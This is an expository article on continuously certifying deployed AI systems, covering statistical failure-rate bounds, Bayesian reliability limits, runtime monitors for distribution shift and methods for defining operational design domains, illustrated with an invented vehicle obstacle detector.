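# Continuous certification of deployed AI systems, from test statistics to runtime monitoring

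## Why a certificate needs evidence from operation

In safety engineering, a certificate is a recorded finding that a system meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. For an AI system, the finding usually rests on tests that the developer or an outside body ran before deployment. In continuous certification, the operator keeps collecting evidence while the system runs, and whoever granted the certificate uses that evidence to renew, narrow or withdraw it.

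The term "continuous certification" covers several related proposals and some partial practices, with no single agreed standard. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers and regulators keep revising a list of permitted pairs of use and context. Its precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration, which first allows a drug for limited uses under close oversight and widens them later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "live certification", in which a certificate is suspended pending review when something it depends on changes materially. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, treats "continuous recertification" as a pattern across several studies. One of its examples is SMIRK, an automotive system that combines a written safety argument with a monitor for unfamiliar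 inputs.

Much of this has not yet been put into practice. *R-BED* (2026), an AI evaluation framework that treats an expired authorization as no authorization, describes its protocol as proposed and its schedules and thresholds as illustrative defaults. In this framework, "continuous" means combining constant monitoring with calendar reviews, scheduled challenges and reassessments triggered by particular events, without having to rerun every test all the time.

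### What a certificate contains

A usable certificate for a learned system needs five entries: the requirement, the system version, the conditions, a failure rate, and the level of confidence in that rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) divides the work of filling them in between an authority and a sampling procedure. The authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs. The sampling procedure then computes an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is no higher than the acceptable probability. The authority's step is a value judgment, because testing cannot determine how many missed pedestrians are tolerable. Levy and Perl compare it to aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

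The conditions for which the developer designed the system and the authority approved it are usually called the operational design domain (ODD). They typically include weather, lighting, location and speed.

In an invented example, a vehicle uses a camera and a neural network to detect obstacles in its path. Its ODD includes driving by day and by night. The developer tests one fixed version in 3,000 independent encounters with an obstacle.

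| Conditions | Encounters | Obstacles missed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2,700 | 9 | 0.33% |
| Night | 300 | 6 | 2.0% |
| All | 3,000 | 15 | 0.5% |

The 0.5% is the failure rate in a sample. A certificate needs a failure-rate bound, which is a number that the true rate does not exceed at a stated level of confidence, and this bound will be somewhat higher than 0.5%.

These rates are per encounter, while safety targets are often set per hour, so comparing them requires knowing how many encounters occur in an hour. At two encounters an hour, this detector misses an obstacle about once in 100 hours, and at twenty an hour, about once in 10 hours. Levy and Perl omit this conversion in their case study on emergency braking. They set the limit at one in a billion per operating hour, then compare it directly with the chance that the network misclassifies a disturbed image.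 The conversion requires the number of such images per hour of driving, which depends on the roads and traffic rather than on the network.

Conventional avionics software is approved under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Developers trace each requirement through to the code, and reviewers read the source and analyse its control flow. Developers also test the software extensively, but much of the confidence in it comes from a controlled development process whose every step an inspector can follow. A neural network offers little to follow in this way, because no line of code defines what an obstacle looks like. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that its functions are "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

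The 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) extends traditional "development assurance" with "learning assurance". This covers the correctness and representativeness of the data, the training and its verification, and evidence that the trained model performs adequately on unseen operational data. Approval still depends heavily on the development process, but part of it now depends on the model's behaviour on a sample of data, which supports conclusions only about conditions like those in which the developer collected it.

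### How a sound certificate stops applying

The data a system meets in operation can differ from the data used to test it, which is called distribution shift. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured its effect on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The network made an error in about 20% of 2,212 ordinary test images. The researchers then artificially degraded the same images and tested the same network again. Its error rate rose to 29% with heavy fog, 62% with heavy defocus blur and 82% with heavy noise.

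The failure rate can also change while every input stays within the tested range. One in ten of the obstacle detector's test encounters were at night. If the operator switches the vehicle to evening deliveries and half its encounters come after dark, the same observed day and night failure rates give an overall rate of 1.17%, more than double the original 0.5%, even though the developer tested both kinds of encounter.

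The system can change as well, through a retrained network, a different camera or new software between the two. EASA's guidance avoids part of this problem by covering only models that the developer has frozen at the time of approval. Levy and Perl would require recertification after any material update or change of domain, which leaves open what "material" means. In aviation, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a software tool that engineers use in certification work stays qualified with no further work if its version, environment and requirements, among other things, all stay identical. If something does change, however small the change looks, the test is whether it affects the relation between the tool's outputs and the certification objectives. This rule is sensible but hard to apply to a retrained network, because nobody can tell from the weights which outputs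 have changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should trigger recertification for the most advanced general-purpose models.

The original estimate may also have been wrong even if nothing has changed since. Chance explains some of these cases, because a correctly computed 95% bound can lie below the true rate up to one time in twenty. Averages that hide weak spots are probably the more serious source of error. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a person detector on a large public set of driving images. Pooled over all conditions, it found 65% of 24,650 people, a figure with almost no statistical uncertainty. It found 218 of 375 (58%) on rainy nights and 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. The pooled figure was precise but did not show how the detector performed in that fog, and 22 cases are too few to establish how bad it is there.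 The obstacle detector's estimate, based on six misses in 300 night encounters, has the same weakness in a milder form.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes that approval can be suspended or revoked after a material incident, if the evidence was inaccurate or incomplete, or if the system has changed beyond its approved scope. It adds that a regulator may change the threshold, in which case the certificate lapses even though its evidence was accurate.

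A certificate needs evidence from operation mainly because changed conditions, or an estimate that was wrong from the start, mostly show up in use. A good log of versions and parts will reveal changes to the system itself.

### The chain from test results to a decision

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, consider a one-time assessment before deployment poorly suited to systems whose models, data and surroundings keep changing. The alternative is a series of steps, each producing something the next one needs.

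1. Test statistics turn counts of failures into failure-rate bounds, separately for day and night if the numbers allow it. Comparing the bounds with the requirement shows where the system is good enough.
2. That comparison fixes the permitted conditions. The safety envelope is the region of conditions and system states in which the evidence supports safe operation, and it can be smaller than the ODD. If the ODD includes rain and the developer tested only in dry weather, rain lies outside the envelope. The operator must then restrict the vehicle or test more, which is also what Herd and colleagues suggest for fog at dawn.
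3. Inside the permitted conditions, a monitor tracks the system in operation and can raise an alarm. It usually computes a score, and the detection threshold is the value of the score at which the alarm goes off. Developers set the threshold on a calibration set, data that they kept out of training for the purpose. The threshold comes with two expected error rates: the miss rate, which is the share of real failures that raise no alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of acceptable cases, or acceptable periods of operation, that do.
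4. Tests of the failure rate in operation compare what happens on the road with the certified bound. They yield either continued support for the bound or an alarm that the rate has gone up.
5. An alarm of either kind can bring in the fallback, a simpler and separately assured behaviour that takes over from the AI component. For the vehicle this might mean slowing down and stopping. Each takeover leaves a record of when it happened and why.
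6. Engineers add these records, together with the operating data, to the original test results. The updated evidence yields new bounds and a list of assumptions that no longer hold, all of which goes into the assurance case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe.
7. The authority or the operator then decides to keep, restrict or withdraw the approval. A restriction changes the permitted conditions, and the thresholds and tests that depend on them need another look.

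The detector's failure rate is the share of obstacles it misses. "Miss rate" here refers only to the monitor, and means the share of the detector's failures that the monitor lets through.

A weak step in a certification argument can undermine later steps without causing a visible accident. Zheng and colleagues point out that a distribution shift may invalidate the calibration behind one of a vehicle's alarm thresholds even while the vehicle continues to drive safely. They also insist that a threshold estimated from tests remains empirical evidence, however rigorous the mathematics around it. They say that principled rules for how new evidence should strengthen or cancel old claims have yet to be developed.

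### Three monitoring questions that are easily confused

"Monitoring" can mean at least three things: checking whether an input lies within the tested conditions, estimating whether a particular output is likely to be wrong, and determining whether the overall failure rate has risen, which requires evidence from more than one case.

A model can get familiar inputs wrong and unfamiliar ones right, so detecting unfamiliar inputs is an imperfect way to catch errors. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and counted how many of an image classifier's errors it would stop. They used 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two types of network. The detector did best on images of objects from classes the network had never learned, where every answer is bound to be wrong, but it still typically missed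 more than 7% of the errors because the network also failed on ordinary images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were blurred, altered in brightness or deliberately deceptive, and it also rejected many correct answers. These results may overstate how well the detector would work in deployment, because each experiment mixed ordinary images with a whole set of unfamiliar ones. Where unfamiliar inputs are rare, errors on ordinary inputs would make up a larger share of the total.

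Dario and colleagues ran both kinds of check on their runway network. Two of their monitors check the input, and one checks the network's response to it. They report their results as shares of all test images. The results below are for the ordinary images, converted into miss rates and false-alarm rates.

| Monitor | What it compares | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Aircraft position and attitude with the permitted approach | 77% | 20% |
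| Unfamiliar input | Brightness, saturation, entropy and edges with the training images | 80% | 19% |
| Suspect output | The network's internal values with those from correct detections | 80% | 8% |
| All three together | An alarm from any of them | 52% | 39% |

Combining the monitors helped because they caught largely different failures, but half of the errors still got through, and the system rejected nearly four in ten of its correct results. Dario and colleagues judge this availability insufficient for safety-critical use. Under heavy noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor rejected every image, including the 18% that the network had handled correctly, while the suspect-output monitor missed 94% of the failures.

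Neither kind of check establishes whether the certified failure rate still holds. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) notes that many distribution shifts are harmless and that traditional detection methods cannot distinguish these from harmful ones. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) frames the problem as a hypothesis test. The benchmark is the model's expected loss under nominal conditions. The monitor should raise an alarm only when the current loss exceeds this benchmark by too much, and the probability of a false alarm is capped.

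The evening deliveries show why this needs its own test. Each night encounter belongs to a kind that the developer tested, so a check on the conditions raises no alert. A check on individual outputs may flag a few more cases than before, or none. The change appears only in the number of missed obstacles, which is about 12 in 1,000 encounters where the test results would have predicted 5. Even that number is hard to obtain, because the detector gives the same output for a missed obstacle as for an empty road. Someone has to learn of the miss from a second sensor, a reviewer or a collision.

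## Bounding the failure rate before deployment

The obstacle detector missed 15 of its 3,000 test obstacles. The first step in the chain turns that count into an upper bound on the failure rate. The calculation is easiest to follow for a detector that missed none.

### From counted failures to a bound

Suppose the true failure rate is p and each encounter is independent of the others. The detector then gets through n encounters without a miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester picks a small probability α, often 5%, and looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would be exactly that unlikely:

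(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a system completes n independent test encounters without a failure, the tester can give 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as an upper bound on its failure rate with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. For large n, this bound is about 3/n. For 3,000 clean encounters, it is 0.10%.

With 15 misses, the tester looks instead for the failure rate at which 15 or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%. That means adding up the binomial probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k misses:

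Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed from i = 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n encounters go wrong. There is no simple formula for p, but any statistics package can solve the equation, and for this detector the answer is 0.77%. Statisticians call this value the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound.

Hoeffding's inequality gives another upper bound, with a much simpler formula:

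observed rate + √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

For 15 misses in 3,000 it adds 2.2 percentage points to the observed 0.5%, which makes about 2.7%.

Both bounds are valid, but Hoeffding's is three and a half times as high. Hoeffding's inequality holds for the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1, and its margin is the same whatever the observed rate, so it must be wide enough for the most variable case, a detector that fails half the time. Single results from such a detector have a standard deviation of 0.5, against 0.07 for one that fails 0.5% of the time. The exact bound accounts for the low variability of rare failures. The gap widens as failures get rarer. Four times as many tests cut Hoeffding's margin in half, but they cut the exact bound for a run with no failures to a quarter. Hoeffding's inequality is useful mainly when each test yields a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass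 or a fail, because the binomial calculation does not apply to scores.

| Conditions | Missed | Observed rate | Exact 95% bound | Hoeffding 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 9 of 2,700 | 0.33% | 0.58% | 2.7% |
| Night | 6 of 300 | 2.0% | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| All | 15 of 3,000 | 0.5% | 0.77% | 2.7% |

Each bound in the table has a 5% chance of being too low. For the certificate to give 95% confidence that both the day and night bounds hold, the tester should compute each at 97.5% confidence, which raises them to 0.63% and 4.3%.

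The exact bound is almost twice the observed rate for night encounters, but only about one and a half times the observed rate for all encounters. This ratio depends much more on the number of failures seen than on the number of trials. *Sequential Certification of Threshold Decisions in Rare-Event Risk Prediction* (Foo and Chang, 2026) proves a related result for medical risk models, where the useful information grows with the number of genuine events. In its study of US infant deaths, 300,000 births were too few to certify the decisions about babies who might need referral. The paper also shows that synthetic records generated from the existing data add no independent information. A developer with six night-time misses therefore needs data from more night driving rather than copies of the existing data.

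The bound is valid only if the trials are independent. If the camera takes 30 frames in each of 3,000 encounters with an obstacle, the 90,000 frames still count as only 3,000 trials, because a detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) studied a nuclear plant's protection system and found that assuming independence can make reliability claims extremely optimistic, since software with an unacceptable failure rate can still be very likely to pass a long test without a failure. The bound is also invalid if the developer tries several versions on the same 3,000 encounters and certifies the one that did best.

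### Levy and Perl's two-stage proposal

Levy and Perl's proposal of April 2026 would give regulators a pass mark for bounds of this kind. In the first stage, the authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects a level of accidents that society has implicitly accepted in return for mobility. A second parameter, ε, limits how far an input may vary, for instance through sensor noise or a change of wording. The second stage is the test itself, which needs access only to the system's inputs and outputs. An outside body can therefore repeat it after an update, and the new result either confirms or invalidates the certificate.

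The estimate comes from two existing tools. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment; Levy and Katz, 2021) measures robustness for one input at a time, and gRoMA (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) averages over many inputs. For an image classifier, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly and make many randomly disturbed copies, none of which differs from the original by more than ε at any pixel. Levy and Katz mostly used 1,000 copies.
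2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong class. A copy counts as a failure if this value exceeds a threshold, which Levy and Katz set at 60%.
3. Check whether the recorded values follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to the tails.
4. If they do not, apply the Box–Cox transformation. It replaces each value x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with the logarithm of x if λ is zero, where software picks the λ that brings the values closest to normal. Then test again. If the values still fail, RoMA stops without a result.
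5. Compute the mean and standard deviation, and find the share of the normal curve that lies above the threshold, after transforming the threshold in the same way. This is the estimated failure probability around that image.
6. Repeat for a sample of images from the same class, average the results, and use Hoeffding's inequality to put a margin of error on the average. This last step is gRoMA.

In one example from Levy and Katz, the wrong-class confidence over 10,000 copies averaged 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. The 60% threshold was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so under a normal curve about 4% of copies should exceed it. Counting would also have worked here, since that is some 400 copies. The normal curve is needed when so few copies cross the threshold that their share has to be extrapolated.

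Even for images, the normality assumption often fails without the transformation. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave normally distributed values before the transformation. After it was applied, RoMA produced a result for 82% of the images in one experiment and 90% in another. The estimated failure probability also varied by class, from 0.6% for trucks to 2.9% for cats, which supports setting a separate limit for each class.

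### How well the estimates hold up

Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, checked RoMA's accuracy against Exact Count, an algorithm that divides up the whole input space and computes the exact share of inputs that fail. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small networks, whose true failure rates ranged from 10.6% to 95.4%. RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the true rate on all six networks but too low on four, so they are not upper bounds. Exact Count timed out on the other six networks, including all five from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so RoMA's accuracy on those is unknown.

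Levy and Perl take this agreement as confirmation that the method can provide the assurance needed for mission-critical uses, but the evidence seems much weaker. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when the true rate is 50%, but it is ten million times their later target of 10⁻⁹.

The same 2025 study applied RoMA to two 110-million-parameter versions of BERT that label sentences as positive or negative. When the disturbance replaced words with near-synonyms, the confidence values were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one model and 75% with the other. With typing errors, they were not normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's estimates of the share of misspelled inputs handled correctly, 94.44% and 93.94%, were still close to the 94.61% and 93.84% found by checking every possible single-letter error.

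Levy and Perl acknowledge that their method gives no formal guarantee when the values are not normally distributed. One of their remedies is to redefine the disturbance, for example from typing errors to synonyms, until the values are normal again. The guarantee then no longer covers typing errors, which users will go on making. Their other remedy is to test every input in a small domain, which worked for single-letter errors but quickly requires too much computation as the domain grows.

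### The proposal at one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl's worked example is an automatic emergency braking system with δ = 10⁻⁹. The clean-run formula requires about 4.6 billion trials without a failure to support that figure at 99% confidence. Levy and Perl propose to calculate the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples for a margin of 10⁻⁹. A computer that tests 1,000 images a second would take 53 days to run the clean-run trials and 73 million years to test the Hoeffding sample.

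RoMA avoids these numbers by extrapolating along the normal curve, but the data cannot support extrapolating that far. A tail probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to a point six standard deviations above the mean, while the largest of 1,000 normally distributed values is typically a little over three above it. The Anderson–Darling test can check the curve only where there are data, and two distributions that look the same out to three standard deviations can have tail probabilities that differ by orders of magnitude at six.

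Averaging over a sample of images adds an error that testing more disturbed copies of each image cannot remove. In their evaluation of gRoMA, Levy and colleagues used 100 images per class and reported robustness scores between 99.52% and 99.91%, with a tolerance of five percentage points. They put the chance of a larger error below 0.16% for every class. They calculated this with Hoeffding's inequality, setting the range at five standard deviations either side of the mean, as estimated from the same scores. But the inequality requires a range that is certain in advance, which for a probability is 0 to 1. With a range of 0 to 1 and 100 images, it guarantees only that the chance of overstating robustness by more than five points is at most 61%.

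The sampling also leaves out the most important failures, because gRoMA computes scores only for images that the network already classifies correctly. The network in that evaluation had a test accuracy of 93.7%, so it misclassified about 6% of undisturbed test images, and none of those errors affect the scores. Applied to the obstacle detector, the procedure would discard all 15 misses and measure how stable the other 2,985 detections are, which is useful to know but different from the failure rate.

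The missing conversion from failures per image to failures per hour could also change the result greatly. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If each were an independent chance to fail, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would allow 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures an hour, which is 36,000 times the hourly target. Real images are not independent, so the true factor is probably smaller.

The braking case is an illustration without measured results, so it would not have exposed any of this. It lists glare, lens scratches and sensor noise as disturbances and divides the permitted risk among them, but it does not specify a network, a number of images or a failure rate. Levy and Perl list certifying a real deployed system as future work.

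These objections apply less to the two-stage structure than to the tools. An authority could set δ per encounter, and the developer could count misses in independent encounters that resemble actual use and compute the exact bound. With a limit of 1%, the obstacle detector would pass by day, with a bound of 0.58%, and fail at night, with a bound of 3.9%. How much the night figure should count overall depends on how often the vehicle drives after dark. The choice of bound also matters, since the pooled result passes at 0.77% with the exact method but fails at 2.7% with Hoeffding's. Levy and Perl warn that a bound as conservative as Hoeffding's may lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

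### Why testing alone cannot show ultra-high reliability

Two papers from 1993 described the difficulty of bounding the failure rate at 10⁻⁹ for ordinary software. Their arguments don't depend on how the program works internally, so they apply directly to neural networks.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) considers a system whose allowed probability of failure is 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester running one copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. If the system handles ten inputs a second, the allowed failure probability per input is 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.

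Finding and fixing faults during testing does not help enough. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from six experimental programs whose failure rates fell as programmers removed bugs. For one program, the trend reached the target failure rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of testing.

They allow one exception, for a system that receives one input a month and that testers can run on each input in a tenth of a second. Testing it would take only 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might come close to this, but a vehicle's obstacle detector works continuously. Herd and colleagues also consider it impractical to demonstrate driving safety by mileage alone when catastrophic events are rare.

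Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure rate, and updates it with test results. Assume a constant failure rate and an assessor with no useful prior knowledge. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

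t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A thousand failure-free hours therefore justify 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be failure-free, and the same confidence in the next billion hours requires a billion failure-free hours first. Littlewood and Strigini add that an assessor who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but is willing to test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million-hour median before testing starts.

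They treat the 10⁻⁹ requirement as meaningful. For a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it corresponds to roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, which is a reasonable target. But they argue that a developer might well meet the requirement and have no way of knowing it.

### Prior evidence and conservative Bayesian bounds

An assessor certifying a system considers not only test results but also how the developer built it and how similar systems have performed. Littlewood and Strigini accept this evidence in principle and calculate how much confidence it justifies. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a probability of about 92%, which is far from near-certainty, even on the generous assumption that the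 new project is just like the old ones.

A second difficulty is that a full prior distribution contains many beliefs for which the assessor has no evidence. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example 90% confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering goal. The method then searches all the priors consistent with that statement for the one that gives the least favourable answer. It developed out of work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011).

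*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much the required testing can depend on the exact shape of the prior. An assessor who starts with a uniform prior, under which every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely, needs 4,602 failure-free trials to be 99% sure that the next 46 will also succeed. If the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities for three ranges of failure rate and assumes the worst case consistent with them, the requirement rises to 46,861. The uniform prior's exact shape therefore reduces the required testing by about nine-tenths, and the assessor may have no evidence for that shape.

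For a bound on the failure rate after a clean run, the worst case has a simple form. Let a be the assessor's initial confidence that the rate is no higher than the goal g, and let b be the bound to be certified, with b above g. After n trials without failure, the lowest confidence in b that is consistent with the assessor's belief is

a(1 − g)ⁿ / [ a(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ ]

The worst-case prior assumes that a good system only just meets the goal g and that a bad one is only just worse than b, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) uses a = 90% and g = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ for a vehicle's safety monitor. Reaching 95% confidence in b = 10⁻⁹ then takes about 840 million failure-free trials, compared with 3 billion for the clean-run bound. The saving is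 modest, and it depends on already being 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than g, which is a stronger claim than b.

That starting point is hard to justify for a perception network. Salako and Muhammad suggest supporting it with independent tests, robustness analyses, rigorous development and experience with comparable systems, and advise repeating the calculation with other defensible values of a. But the comparable systems they cite are pedestrian detectors that kept making errors on every benchmark.

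A single failure can also raise the number of trials required, from 46,861 to 52,320 in the 2025 example. In the 2026 paper, the effect of a failure depends on whether the log records its type. A safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly, and an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred can end up more confident than one who knows which kind it was. Records that omit the type can therefore lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor uses a conservative method. Under one set of prior beliefs, an assessor who knows the type loses all confidence after one failure, and no later run of successes restores it. The remedy is to justify a small minimum probability for each type of failure, using evidence about that type.

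### Asking less of the AI component

Another option is to add a second sensor. If it can catch the obstacles that the camera misses, neither sensor has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a radar misses at most 1% of obstacles. Multiplying this by the camera's 0.77% gives 0.0077% for both together, but only if they fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this is rarely a safe assumption because some inputs are difficult for every version of a system, so a failure by one makes a failure by another more likely. Their evidence came from separately written programs, and a camera and a radar may well have less in common than those. The developer can avoid the assumption by testing the two sensors together. If no obstacle in 3,000 encounters gets past both, the 95% bound on joint failure is 0.10%, which is 13 times the figure from multiplication but doesn't assume that the sensors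 fail independently.

The remaining option is to set a less demanding target for the AI component and rely on the rest of the system to provide the additional safety. Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow designers to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so they had to reach their plants' safety goals with separate protection mechanisms. Showing that a component meets a target of 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, which is expensive for a vehicle developer but possible.

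DO-178A, an earlier edition of the airborne software standard, set no numerical requirement for software errors because its drafters did not trust the available estimation methods. Littlewood and Strigini object that the risk analysis for the whole aircraft still needs a figure for the software, even if nobody can demonstrate one. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

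An operator can also limit the claim to a shorter period. Littlewood and Strigini's formula shows that, with no prior knowledge, 1,000 hours without failure support 95% confidence that about the next 53 hours will also be free of failure. Salako and Muhammad describe a staged deployment based on similar reasoning, in which a small fleet starts with a short horizon and each further period of safe operation justifies a longer one. The early vehicles still carry a risk that nobody has ruled out, but there are few of them, and the evidence grows as long as somebody is checking for failures.

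## Defining and monitoring the permitted conditions

A failure-rate bound holds only for conditions like those in the test, so the developer has to write those conditions down in a form the vehicle can check while it drives. This is usually a list of variables with a permitted range for each.

### Ranges on named variables

The runway detector that Dario and colleagues tested has six such ranges. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees off to either side, with further limits on roll, pitch and yaw. The ODD also requires clear daylight, no fog or rain and a full view of the runway, but the monitor checks only the six numbers because the dataset contains no weather records. Enforcing the fog limit in operation would require a sensor that measures fog.

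Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, would have developers record the distribution of each variable as well as its range. (They write for EASA's scheme, which calls the conditions for the whole system the operational domain and keeps "ODD" for those of the AI component.)

Test results can turn the list of conditions in an operational design domain (ODD) into a safety envelope, which includes only the conditions where the system meets a set limit. The obstacle detector meets a 1% limit by day but not at night, so its safety envelope includes only daylight, although its ODD also includes night.

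Day and night are already separate categories, but the developer has to divide speed, rainfall and distance into bands. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) object in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that such divisions are arbitrary and that the number of combinations grows rapidly. Five variables with four bands each give 1,024 combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1% in each combination, with 95% confidence for each, would take 299 encounters without a failure per combination, or about 306,000 in all.

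### Combinations that nobody tested

Giving each variable its own range takes much less work than accounting for combinations, but the resulting region can include conditions that no test covered. Suppose the obstacle detector's test encounters were at up to 50 km/h by day and up to 30 km/h at night, with none at dusk. Separate ranges would permit any speed up to 50 km/h at any light level, including 50 km/h in the dark.

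A convex hull, the shape an elastic band would take stretched around the test points, does somewhat better because it excludes the corner at 50 km/h in the dark. But it also includes everything between the test points, so it permits 40 km/h at dusk, where the developer has no data.

### Deriving the region from data

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method from the German Aerospace Center for defining a region that follows the data more closely. The method takes as input records of operating conditions, each a list of numbers such as altitude and speed, plus any records that an expert has marked as outside the ODD.

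1. Set some of the acceptable records aside as a calibration set, and merge the remaining ones that the recording equipment cannot tell apart.
2. Place a bell-shaped bump on each remaining record. Its height is 1 at the record itself and falls towards 0 with distance.
3. Choose the width of each bump from the distance to the nearest other record. In well-covered areas it approaches √(ln N) times the median gap between neighbours, where N is the number of records. For 1,000 records that is about 2.6 gaps. Isolated records get much narrower bumps.
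4. Check the score at every record marked as outside. If one scores too high, narrow the bump that contributes most to it, and repeat until none does.
5. Set the threshold from the calibration set, using conformal prediction, so that at most a chosen share of future acceptable records will fall outside.

For a new point x, the height of the bump on record i is

αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ Σ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / σᵢₖ ), summed over the variables k

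where σᵢₖ is the squared width of the bump along variable k. The total score combines all the bumps:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two bumps have heights of 0.6 and 0.5 at a point and all others are negligible there, the point scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The point is inside the ODD if its score reaches the threshold. Many overlapping bumps push the score very close to 1, so a score of 0.99 is not a 99% probability.

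On artificial two-dimensional shapes with 1,000 records, the new kernel method beat the convex hull where the true region was split or curved. Each estimate was scored by dividing the area it shared with the true region by the total area the two covered together. The kernel method scored 0.855 against the hull's 0.488 for a region made of two separate discs, and 0.775 against 0.338 for a banana shape. Established density estimators ranked points about as well as the kernel method, and often slightly better. A stronger reason to use the kernel method is that the same records always give the same region, whatever their order, which an auditor can check.

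The aviation experiments used 622,110 recorded states from the vertical part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system and 385,925 from the horizontal part. The researchers knew the true ODD, so they could check the method's results against it. With the threshold set to exclude at most 10% of future acceptable records, more than 99% of the points that the method accepted lay inside the true ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the test points inside the true ODD for the vertical system and 46% for the horizontal one. These results are consistent with the 10% target, which applies to new records from the same source, because the test points also covered parts of the ODD that the recorded flights had never visited. Rejecting conditions inside the ODD is safer than accepting conditions outside it, but it would make the system unavailable in many conditions that its designers intended.

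Another test removed a region in which two aircraft are within 300 feet vertically and 8 seconds of their closest approach. The convex hull accepted 54.7% of new points from this region. The kernel method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% when it was given other points from the region as examples to exclude. Those examples constrain the score only where they lie, so they don't protect against a dangerous region that nobody has marked.

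The results were worse with more variables. In a five-dimensional test with 1,000 records and a fixed threshold of 0.5, the method accepted 86% of the points outside the true region. Setting the threshold from calibration data largely fixed the problem, and the method then rejected at least 93.6% of outside points across three test shapes, including the five-dimensional one. A road vehicle's ODD may well have more than five variables, so the calibration step seems essential.

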